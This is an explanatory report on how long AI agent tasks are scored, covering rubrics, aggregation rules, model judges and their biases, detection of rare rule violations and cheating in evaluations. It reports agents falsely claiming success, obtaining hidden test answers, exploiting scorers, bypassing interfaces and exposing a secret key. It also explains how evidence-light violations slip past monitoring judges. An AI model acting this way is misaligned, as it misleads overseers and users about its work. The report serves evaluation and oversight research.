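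Starace and colleagues gave credit for code and execution so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. But the kinds of credit aren't interchangeable. OpenAI's model o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, and 24.4% on the full version with the same harness. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of just 0.48.

The tree has one clear advantage over a flat list. Splitting one documentation criterion into five makes documentation count five times as much in a flat, unweighted rubric. In a tree, the five new criteria share the weight of the old one.

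In the main experiment, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, o1 scored 26.6%, and the best of three attempts by people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work. These models are from 2024, so their scores are only a historical baseline.

The sample of 20 papers is a more serious limitation than Starace and colleagues suggest. The 8,316 separate requirements they point to only partly make up for it, because criteria for the same paper tend to be met or missed together. For example, an agent that doesn't supply the script for running its experiments gets zero on every execution and result criterion. For generalising to other papers, the effective sample size is much closer to 20 than to 8,316.

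### Three ways to combine criteria

PaperBench's formula is an average, which allows success on one criterion to make up for failure on another. A stricter rule gives credit only if the agent meets every criterion. In between is an average with must-pass criteria, where failing any of these sets the whole score to zero. If cᵢ is 1 when the agent meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, the three rules are:

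- Average: S = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ
- All required: S = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
- Average with must-pass criteria: S = (product of the must-pass cⱼ) × Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 equally weighted criteria, independently of the others, its average score is 95%, but its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If three of the criteria are must-pass, so that failing any of them sets the whole score to zero, the expected score is about 82%.

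The 36% figure assumes that criteria fail independently. With the same 95% average, at one extreme every deliverable could fail exactly one criterion, so that none is fully correct. At the other, one deliverable in 20 could fail every criterion while the rest are perfect, so that 95% are fully correct. Someone who needs to know how often the work is entirely right can't calculate it from the average and has to ask for it separately.

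In the shop example, the agent met 8 of 10 equally weighted criteria. The table compares its patch with two others. Staying inside the payments folder is the must-pass criterion in this comparison.

| Patch | Criteria it fails | Average | All required | Must-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's patch | Changes shared settings; adds no new test | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A patch with two minor faults | Adds no new test; has unclear comments | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
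| A tidy patch that changes shared settings | Changes shared settings | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three patches, the one with the highest average score changes settings for the whole shop. Requiring a patch to meet every criterion gives all three the same score, so an unclear comment lowers the score as much as an unauthorised change does. Only the must-pass rule ranks first the patch that the shop's owner could most safely accept.

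Giving more weight to staying in the folder would have a similar effect only if the weight were very large. *AgencyBench* scores a task by the share of criteria met and counts 60% or more as a pass. The agent's patch would fail under that rule only if staying in the folder counted more than four times as much as any other criterion. None of the three rules penalises the false claim in the agent's report, because the rubric has no criterion for whether the report is true.

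PaperBench has a must-pass rule that agents may not use the original authors' code. The testers searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, found 10 violations in 646 runs, and set those scores to zero, however good the replications were.

Stricter rules are also more sensitive to scorer errors. If the scorer wrongly fails 5% of the criteria an agent has met, a perfect deliverable loses 5 points on average under partial credit. If all 20 criteria are required and the errors are independent, it passes only 36% of the time. With PaperBench's 416 criteria per paper, even a 1% rate of wrongful failures would leave a perfect replication with a 1.5% chance of passing. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore practical only with short rubrics or very accurate scorers, and must-pass criteria work best when there are few of them and a program can check them reliably.

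### Partial and complete success on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* reports scores under two of these rules. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines the benchmark's binary accuracy as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and its partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints passed. At launch in June 2026, the best result was 20.6% for binary accuracy and 54.8% for partial score, both from the same runs of Claude Opus 4.8.

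In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% for the company's new flagship model. This is a partial score on a later release of the benchmark, and it covers only the tasks that work without internet access. Comparing it with the 20.6% therefore doesn't show that the success rate more than tripled in under three months.

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collects results for several models under both rules. The table combines some of them with the launch results.

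| Model | Tasks | Partial score | Every checkpoint met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All 108, June release | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | All 108, June release | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108, June release | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline subset, August release | 64.1% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset, August release | 70.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset, August release | 72.6% | None reported |

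The fairer comparison is between 54.8% and 72.6%, a gain of about 18 points, but not all of that gain is due to better models. According to Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6% when OpenAI launched it and 65.7% on the offline subset, so the change of tasks and setup may account for about 3 of the 18 points. If GPT-6 Astra follows the same pattern as the models above it in the table, it completes between 35% and 40% of the tasks.

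That estimate is rough because Zhu, Fan and colleagues copied most of these figures from other reports, and some may not be for the 82-task subset. Their Claude Opus 4.8 entry appears under the 82-task heading but has the same two numbers as the launch run on all 108 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest partial score on Steel.dev, 77.9%, and fully completed 41.7% of tasks. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run, so it is hard to compare with the others.

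The two rules can also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 by partial score but 5 points behind by complete success. That 5-point gap is fewer than six tasks and could be chance, but a separate analysis of one run per model suggests a real difference in how they fail. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 31%. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to make progress on fewer tasks but complete a larger share of them.

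Success on one checkpoint is far from independent of success on the others. If Claude Opus 4.8 had met each of 27 checkpoints with a separate 54.8% chance, it would have completed less than one task in ten million. It completed a fifth of them and averaged about 43% on the rest. A partial score of 55% therefore combines finished work, half-finished work and failures. Someone deciding whether to let an agent file expense claims unsupervised would need to know the proportion of each.

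Task scores can also leave out harm to the user. *OSWorld 2.0* has eight safety checks for side effects, which apply to some of the tasks, but they do not affect the task score, according to *Computer Use*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark. In one run, an agent uploaded a project as instructed and exposed a secret access key in one of its files. In another, it saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left and went ahead with a 372 MB download, which filled the disk.

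Unlike a must-pass rule, separate safety results let readers see both how capable an agent is and how much damage it does. But a headline score such as "72.6%" leaves out the damage.

### When two scorers disagree about the same work

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same deliverables in several ways. Its 67 workplace tasks involve documents in up to ten languages. Each task has a rubric with an average of about six weighted criteria, which scripts check, for instance by looking for the right figures in a spreadsheet. Some tasks also have unit tests. A model judge separately scored each deliverable from 0 to 1 for qualities such as coherence and faithfulness to the source documents.

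The rubric scores and the unit tests unsurprisingly agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88, since both check much the same things. The correlation between the rubric scores and the judge's scores was only 0.23 across 2,010 deliverables. It was 0.02 among deliverables with a rubric score of at least 0.5, so one score was practically no help in predicting the other.

The two sets of scores are also distributed differently. About 82% of the deliverables scored at least 0.5 on the rubric. The judge's scores tended towards the extremes, with 49.4% of deliverables getting 0.8 or more and 33.2% getting exactly zero. In 415 cases the rubric score was at least 0.8 and the judge's score at most 0.4, while the reverse happened in 93. Many of the 415 were long written pieces, such as fact-checks and contract analyses. The 298 deliverables with a perfect rubric score averaged only 0.59 from the judge.

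Li and colleagues conclude that the judge isn't suitable for ranking models but is the only one of their scorers that can detect poor writing or reasoning in a deliverable that passes every automatic check. Both conclusions are plausible. The correlations can't show which scorer was right about the 415 disputed cases, and a judge that gives a third of all work a zero may be making many errors. The correlations do show that whether a task counts as completed on the same benchmark can depend heavily on who or what scores it.

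The rubrics also vary in strictness. In many of the commerce tasks, one arithmetic or formatting error ruins the whole deliverable and brings the score close to zero. The same kind of error in a legal task lowers the score by a few points. An agent's lower average in commerce partly results from how the rubrics combine their criteria, so it does not necessarily mean the agent is worse at commerce.

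### Comparing whole deliverables

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) bases its main score on expert comparisons rather than fixed criteria. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experts in the occupation compare a model's deliverable with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and decide whether the model's is better, worse or about as good. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

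The method doesn't require anyone to predict every way the work could go wrong. An experienced lawyer can reject a brief for a mistake that no rubric author anticipated. In the shop example, the human reviewer objected to the settings edit without needing a criterion for it. Experts can also weigh faults against one another as they would at work, instead of applying preset weights.

Pairwise comparison with human work loses much of the information in a rubric score. A win rate of 50% means the model does as well as the professionals it is compared with, but both may often be wrong. The win rate also leaves out how much better or worse the model's work is. A brief that loses because of clumsy wording counts the same as one that loses because it cites an invented case, so an agent that produces better work nine times in ten and disastrous work the tenth time still gets 90%. Comparing two finished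 files also doesn't show whether the agent stayed within its authorised scope.

Comparison is also slow and hard to repeat. Each new model needs fresh judgments, and different experts may prefer different things, whereas anyone can reapply a published rubric. Experts can recover some of the detail by giving reasons for their choices, but sorting those reasons into categories amounts to writing a rubric afterwards.

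### What a rubric's author can foresee

The best argument for rubrics is that they cover more of what users care about. A rubric could check for the missing tests, poor documentation and other quality problems that METR found in patches that passed their unit tests. *AgencyBench* uses one model judge to read the code for quality and logic, and another to look at screenshots and recordings of the finished program in use. Some *OSWorld 2.0* tasks require the agent to ask the user for missing information, such as proof of funds for a visa application, and the weaker agents submitted the form without it.

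Partial credit can also measure progress on tasks that no agent can finish. On the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take people longer than 163 minutes, none of the models compared met every checkpoint, yet their partial scores stayed well above zero. Tests of simulated network attacks count completed steps for a similar reason. Partial credit also gives a more precise result from the same number of tasks, because for a given average, task scores between 0 and 1 never vary more than pass-or-fail scores and usually vary less.

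A rubric can grade only the parts of an agent's process that the scorer can see. *OSWorld 2.0* scores the final state of the computer, so that agents can use any valid route. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Neither method would lower the score if the final state was correct. A rubric could forbid such methods, but someone would have to read the trajectory to enforce the rule.

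The main weakness of rubrics is that the people who write them have to foresee what can go wrong. For example, one task in *OSWorld 2.0* asks for the shortest walking route. If the rubric checks only that the route passes through the right places, an agent can get full credit for a driving route. Test runs and reviews catch some of these gaps before release, but they mainly catch mistakes that current agents make. A more capable agent may meet the criteria in ways that neither the reviewers nor earlier agents tried. This seriously limits rubrics as a measure of safety, because the failures that matter most are often new.

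Careful rubric writers can reduce the problem, but doing so takes a lot of work. Starace and colleagues found it difficult to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted. Long rubrics also take a long time to score. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one replication attempt, so PaperBench uses a model judge instead.

Rubric scores are also less reliable when developers or agents can aim at the criteria. To prevent this, PaperBench hides the rubric from the agent during the attempt. In *AgencyBench*, when an agent scores below 60%, a simulated user tells it which criteria it failed and why, and the agent tries again. This feedback is realistic, since real customers complain too, but a pass on the second attempt is stronger evidence that the agent can fix listed faults than that it would have noticed them by itself.

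If a rubric is public, hiding it during the test doesn't stop a developer from training a model on it later. *RSIAgent* indicates how much preparation for specific tasks can achieve, even without access to the checkpoints or any change to the model. Zhu, Fan and colleagues let their agent practise on exercises designed using the test instructions, and keep notes. Its partial score on *OSWorld 2.0* rose from 72.0% to 79.0%, and its rate of complete success from 37.8% to 42.7%. The notes may contain useful knowledge about the software, but these results can't show how much of the gain would carry over to tasks the agent hadn't prepared for.

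## Using a language model as the judge

Many benchmarks, like PaperBench, use a language model as the judge because people take so long to apply a rubric. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 hours of skilled labour to establish whether AI outputs met 2,458 criteria. This works out to about 12 minutes per criterion, including two independent verdicts and a further review where they differed. Model judges are much cheaper than people, but they also make mistakes, some of which depend on who or what produced the work being judged.

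### From the agent's work to a verdict

The benchmark's developers must first choose what the judge reads. For research reports, Peng and colleagues gave the judge the question and the finished report. For programming tasks, they gave it the whole trajectory, including the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Only a judge with the trajectory could detect the false claim in the shop example, and it would have to detect a missing step in a very long record.

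Some judges also work from evidence that other agents collect. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 129 real requests to coding agents. One agent inspects the finished code, another runs the program and takes screenshots, and the judge grades the program on what they find. In one task, a model wrote a login service that got good grades for readability but zero for execution, because it didn't compile. A judge that only read the code could easily have missed the compilation failure.

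Evaluators also have to decide how many criteria to put in each call to the judge. Checking one criterion per call lets the judge focus on a single requirement, but it has to reread the whole trajectory each time. With 27 criteria and a trajectory of 49,400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the judge reads about 1.3 million tokens to grade one run.

The judge then returns a verdict, usually with a short justification. The verdict may be yes or no, a grade such as 0, 1 or 2, or a score out of 10. Developers can also ask for several verdicts and take the majority or the average. Shi and colleagues average three verdicts and gather the evidence again for each one, so the repeats also capture variation in what the evidence-gathering agents find.

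### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge that looks for some property can make two kinds of error. It can miss the property where it is present (a false negative, FN) or report it where it is absent (a false positive, FP). If TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" verdicts, then

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN),

specificity = TN / (TN + FP),

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

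Sensitivity is the share of cases with a given property that the judge labels as having it, and specificity is the share of cases without the property that the judge labels as lacking it. When the judge grades against a rubric, the property is usually meeting a criterion, so a false positive gives the agent undeserved credit. When the judge searches for misconduct, a false positive wrongly flags the agent for misconduct.

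Balanced accuracy is useful when one answer is much more common than the other. In the coding half of Peng and colleagues' data, agents met 698 criteria and failed 145. A judge that always answered "met" would be right 82.8% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

The formula for unit-test scores works for judges too. If an agent really meets a share p of its criteria, the share q that the judge marks as met is

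q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

As with unit tests, the judge's errors narrow the measured gap between strong and weak agents. They multiply every difference in average score by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 if both are 90%. This is a modest loss when comparing average scores, as long as the judge has the same error rates on both agents' work.

### RuVerBench

Peng and colleagues' benchmark, RuVerBench, measures how accurately judges decide whether an agent's output meets a criterion. It has 1,615 cases from research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 from coding trajectories, which average 49,400. The coding criteria cover how the agent worked as well as what it produced. Two groups of people independently labelled all the cases and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

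The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the 18 models tested as judges. It also divides the coding results into four categories: doing the requested task, planning, using tools correctly, and following rules.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding | Task | Planning | Tools | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
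| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 72.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 83.3 | 64.7 | 70.2 |
| People (average of two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 | – | – | – | – |

The best judges come very close to the human averages. But the human average of 90.5 for coding combines 94.8 for the hired annotators with 86.2 for an internal group, so GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group and clearly worse than the hired annotators. The comparison also favours people, because the researchers re-examined only the cases on which the two groups disagreed. When both groups made the same mistake, it became the official answer, and a judge that got it right was marked wrong.

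In the coding categories, the median judge scored lowest on tools and rules, at about 76 on each, compared with about 81 on task and planning. This weakness matters for safety because many safety requirements are rules about what an agent may do with its tools. But the three leading judges don't consistently share it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on tools, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best on rules.

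Small differences in the table don't mean much. If the 145 unmet coding criteria are spread evenly, each category has about 36, which gives a category score a standard error of around 3 points. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on coding could therefore be due to chance. The drop from research reports to coding is more convincing because it appears for every judge except one small model that was close to guessing on the reports.

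### What the judges got wrong

Peng and colleagues read the leading judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. A judge sometimes accepted partial evidence as if the agent had met the whole criterion, or added requirements that weren't in the criterion, such as particular wording.

In one example, adapted from a real case, an agent has hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a payment key, the agent refuses but explains that its workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. To meet the criterion, the agent must avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge passes the agent because it refused to reveal the key, even though it revealed the rule.

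The judges also made different mistakes. The errors made by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding and often treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were the lenient ones. Replacing one good judge with another could therefore raise or lower an agent's score.

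Some of the strictness may come from the instructions. The people labelling the data had a long guideline with rules for partial evidence and missing context. The coding judges had a much shorter prompt, with an instruction to fail an agent that did not follow a requirement "when it should apply" but no rule for deciding when that was.

### Prompts, batches and votes

The researchers tried several ways of running the judges, using six models and a fifth of the data. A "strict" prompt required explicit and complete evidence, and a "flexible" one accepted equivalent wording. On coding, the strict prompt raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and that of GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2.

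Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The evidence for this is thin, since Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six models on coding and had the second-largest change. Also, a fifth of the coding data contains only about 29 unmet criteria, so about five changed verdicts could account for a 9-point swing. A safer conclusion is that developers should test the exact prompt they intend to use.

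Batching several criteria into one call had little consistent effect on the judges' accuracy on research reports. On coding, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by 10 points or more. This loss matters because batching could save developers the most money on long trajectories like these.

Repeated votes by the same judge helped more on coding than on reports, and most of the benefit came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Votes from different models might help more because their errors overlap little. If three judges each made independent errors on 10% of cases, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8%. Real judges' errors aren't fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

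RuVerBench probably overstates how accurate judges usually are. It excludes criteria that are ambiguous, subjective or made up of several independent conditions, and it tests the leading judges at high or maximum reasoning settings. A cheaper judge applying vaguer criteria could make considerably more errors. However, newer models may be better judges than those in the table.

### Agreement figures from three other benchmarks

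Developers often validate their own judge by comparing its judgments with people's on a sample of work. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for *Agent-ValueBench*, a benchmark that measures which value an agent's actions favour when two conflict. The table shows their result alongside those for *AgencyBench* and *Trace2Eval*.

| Benchmark | Sample | Judge's scale | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
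| Agent-ValueBench | 1,080 criteria from 100 trajectories | 0, 1 or 2 | 91.8% exact agreement |
| AgencyBench | 50 tasks | 0 to 10 | Kappa of 0.93 |
| Trace2Eval | 616 grades for 56 programs | 0, 1 or 2 | 93.0% on usable or not; average kappa of 0.173 |

These numbers can't be ranked, even against one another. Exact agreement counts every matching grade, including matches that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

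κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their usual mix of grades but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The two results for *Trace2Eval* show how much this can matter. The 93.0% is how often the judge and the human reference agree on whether a program is at least partly usable (a grade above zero), and the human annotators' figure is almost the same, 92.9%. Two graders who each independently called a random 96% of programs usable would still agree 92% of the time. The kappa uses all three grades and is averaged over 11 qualities, such as robustness and readability. On robustness, the judge was never more than one grade away from the human reference, yet its kappa was zero, as happens when a judge gives every program the same grade.

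People had an average kappa of 0.542 with that reference, but the annotator who set the reference had already seen their scores. A fairer comparison is between the two people's kappa with each other, 0.341, and the judge's average kappa with them, 0.144. Even this comparison may favor the judge, because Shi and colleagues had repeatedly revised its instructions to match the reference for the same 56 programs. They consider the judge good enough to replace some human grading. That seems reasonable for finding programs that don't work at all, but not for making fine distinctions in quality.

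Dong and colleagues' 91.8% is a stricter measure than a usable-or-not figure, because the grades have to match exactly. The most common disagreement was a 2 from the judge where people gave a 1, so the judge tended to give full credit for partly met criteria, as some of the RuVerBench judges did. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out over many criteria. The judge was also very consistent, giving exactly the same grade in five repeated calls for 94.8% of criteria, but a judge can be consistent and still be too generous.

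The kappa of 0.93 for *AgencyBench* is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues don't say whether they used ordinary kappa, which treats 7 against 8 as a complete disagreement, or a weighted version, which gives credit for being close. With scores from 0 to 10, the two can be very different. Measured agreement also depends on the tolerance chosen. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, the judge was within 0.25 of the average human score on 68.8% of 48 samples and within 0.5 on 91.7%.

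The choice of sample also affects what an agreement rate measures. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare administration, had reviewers check 30 steps that the judge had passed and 30 that it had failed, and 93.3% of their verdicts matched the judge's. This measures how often the judge's verdicts are right, not what share of failures it catches. Suppose each kind of verdict is right 93.3% of the time, but the judge fails only 2% of an agent's steps. Then about 8.4% of the steps are real failures, and the judge catches fewer than a quarter of them.

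### Looking for rare violations

Safety-relevant events on long tasks are often rare, and a judge that works well for common events can be nearly useless for counting rare ones. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity looks for runs in which the agent broke a rule. In 10,000 runs with a true violation rate of 1%, it flags 90 of the 100 violations and 990 of the 9,900 clean runs. It therefore flags 10.8% of all runs, and only about one flag in twelve is correct.

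| True violation rate | Runs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.9% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but the number of clean runs on which it can raise a false alarm changes. At a 1% violation rate, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half of its flags to be right.

Such a judge can still save people work. Reviewers could read 1,080 flagged runs instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 violations. Problems arise when someone reports the 10.8% flag rate as the violation rate, or uses unchecked flags to punish or retrain an agent.

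If testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the earlier formula to estimate the true rate p from the flagged rate q:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here this gives (0.108 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 1%, as it should. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect disease tests.

When violations are rare, the estimated violation rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the true specificity is 91%, the same 10.8% of flags implies a violation rate of 2.2%. If it is 89%, the formula gives a negative number. Testers would need roughly 3,600 clean runs with human labels to measure a specificity of about 90% to within 1 point. Even with perfectly known error rates, an estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is larger than the 1% violation rate being measured.

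Another reason sensitivity is difficult to measure is that violations are rare among unflagged runs. In the example, the 8,920 unflagged runs contain only 10 violations, so a reviewer who reads 500 of these runs at random will more likely than not find none. Testers can plant violations instead, but planted violations may be easier for the judge to detect than real ones.

The most serious problem is that the formula assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a new version of an agent still breaks a rule in 10% of runs but leaves less obvious evidence, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. The flagged rate drops from 18% to 15%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a violation rate of about 6%, although the true rate is still 10%. Testers therefore need fresh human labels for each new agent, especially when it appears safer than the last.

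### Preference for the same model family

A judge's errors can also depend on which company's model did the work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on instruction-following and programming questions, for which a program can check each criterion. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the output was their own. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures would pass more than 15% of its own. Because the criteria were objective, the bias can't simply be a matter of taste.

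On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. This is as large as many of the differences companies announce between successive models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar effect when judges ranked medical answers. Judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than other judges ranked the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. However, the family's answers included the judge's own, so the study can't separate a preference for answers from related models from a preference for the judge's own answers.

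Both studies used single answers instead of long agent runs, and the size of the effect may differ on long runs. Long-task benchmarks also use judges that score models from their own families. In *AgencyBench*, the text judge is Claude Sonnet 4 and the visual judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro came first in game development and web page design, the two categories that use the visual judge. It may well be better at visual work, but bias in the judge could also have raised its scores. The kappa of 0.93 doesn't rule this out, since a small average bias towards one family could leave overall agreement high.

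Pombal and colleagues found that combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. A panel with judges from three companies could also give those companies a small advantage over a fourth that has no judge on the panel. Leaving out judges from the family being tested avoids this, but then different agents face different judges, some of which may be stricter than others.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested judges with and without a rubric, because the rubric's criteria might reward a particular style of writing. Removing the rubric made little difference, and judges preferred the same answer in a pair 91.5% of the time.

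A more direct remedy is to measure the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a judge's higher scores for its own family may reflect better work as well as favouritism, so comparing average scores isn't enough. Developers can have people label the same sample of work from each family and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each family. This would take more labelling than most of the validations above, which cover only 50 to 100 tasks, trajectories or programs in total.

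### Confident summaries

Agents often finish with a message saying they have completed the task. A judge that relies on this message will be most wrong about the agents whose reports are least honest.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges were poor at detecting false success, in which an agent claims to have finished but hasn't. It measured this by AUROC, roughly the chance that a judge tells a randomly chosen false success from a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, none of the five judges scored above 0.65 with any of the several kinds of prompt tested, even when given the full correct specification of the task. The best result, 0.640, came from a condition called "no_closing", which suggests that leaving out the agent's last message helps a little.

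The judges were even worse at telling false successes from honest failures. They consistently rated agents that admitted failure as worse failures than agents that falsely claimed success. Training agents on these verdicts would reward false claims.

Judges can also fail when they don't see the agent's final message. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and computer apps, GPT-4o scored 0.394, worse than guessing, when it saw only a list of the agent's actions. A checklist then reminded it of the exact rule it needed, that an agent can't complete a task that requires changes if it only reads data. This raised its score to 0.537, still little better than chance. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and current judges may follow such a rule more reliably.

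In a larger experiment on coding agents, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), judges did not accept more incorrect patches when they saw the agent's final message, contrary to expectation. Three judges assessed patches from 21 agent configurations on 100 issues. They saw each patch either alone, with the agent's own final message, or with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. With empty patches and invalid verdicts excluded, the largest increase in acceptance of incorrect patches was 0.40 percentage points.

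The two results are compatible if a summary matters mainly when the other evidence is hard to interpret. A judge can examine the code in a patch directly, but to assess a customer-service conversation it has to work out whether something happened in the airline's or shop's records. The studies also used different judges, so the results may differ because newer models are less influenced by a summary.

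The average may also hide differences between agents. For the Gemini judge, the message's effect on false acceptance ranged from a 20-point decrease for one agent to an 11-point increase for another. The statistical evidence for this variation is weak (p = 0.032 for one judge out of three), but if it is real, a judge may be safe to use on only some agents' reports.

A judge has to see an agent's final message to assess whether the message is honest. For agents that review a set of files, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives the judge the agent's report along with a software record of which files' contents the agent actually received. The judge therefore doesn't have to reconstruct what happened from the agent's account. If the agent missed some files, the judge decides whether it falsely claimed to have read them in full, admitted the gap, or left it out.

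In the shop example, a log of connections to the card processor's test system would serve the same purpose. A judge given the agent's report and the empty log should be able to see the contradiction. This only works for claims about actions that leave a record. Software can log that an agent opened a file, but not whether it read the file carefully.

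## What happens to the score when the agent cheats

A false closing report misleads only a scorer that relies on it. An agent can also get credit for work it hasn't done by tampering with the test or breaking the task's rules, which unit tests, rubrics and model judges can all miss. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within its intended limits. This includes copying a published solution against instructions, even if the solution works, but not finding a legitimate route that nobody had thought of.

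*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a similar definition and counts attempts whether or not they succeed. A failed attempt can be as informative about the model as a successful one, even though only successful cheating raises the score.

### Why long tasks leave more room for cheating

On a benchmark such as MMLU, a model answers short questions with no files to search and no access to the scorer, so the main worry is that the answers were in its training data. An agent on a long task, however, has tools, a working computer and sometimes internet access.

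*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, gives three reasons why cheating gets harder to prevent as tasks get longer. The agent has hours to look for a shortcut, and some attempts to cheat take 30 or 40 steps. The scorers for large projects have many parts, any of which may have a weakness. Cheating also often takes less work, with attempts using 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

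The benchmark's developers audited 20 tasks and found that in 15 of them the agent tried to cheat in at least one run, but no run earned credit by cheating. Other benchmarks are less well protected. *SWE-Marathon* cites a project called TerminalWrench, which found scorers open to cheating in over 15% of tasks across five benchmarks of command-line work.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that wasn't yet on general release. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon by running it on a suite of software tasks and fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In some runs, the agent obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

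The estimate depends on how METR counts those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The interval for the standard rule doesn't contain the estimates from the other two, because it doesn't account for uncertainty about which rule is right.

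The choice also changes the model's ranking. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model. At 71 hours it would be far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and at 270 hours it could supposedly do jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

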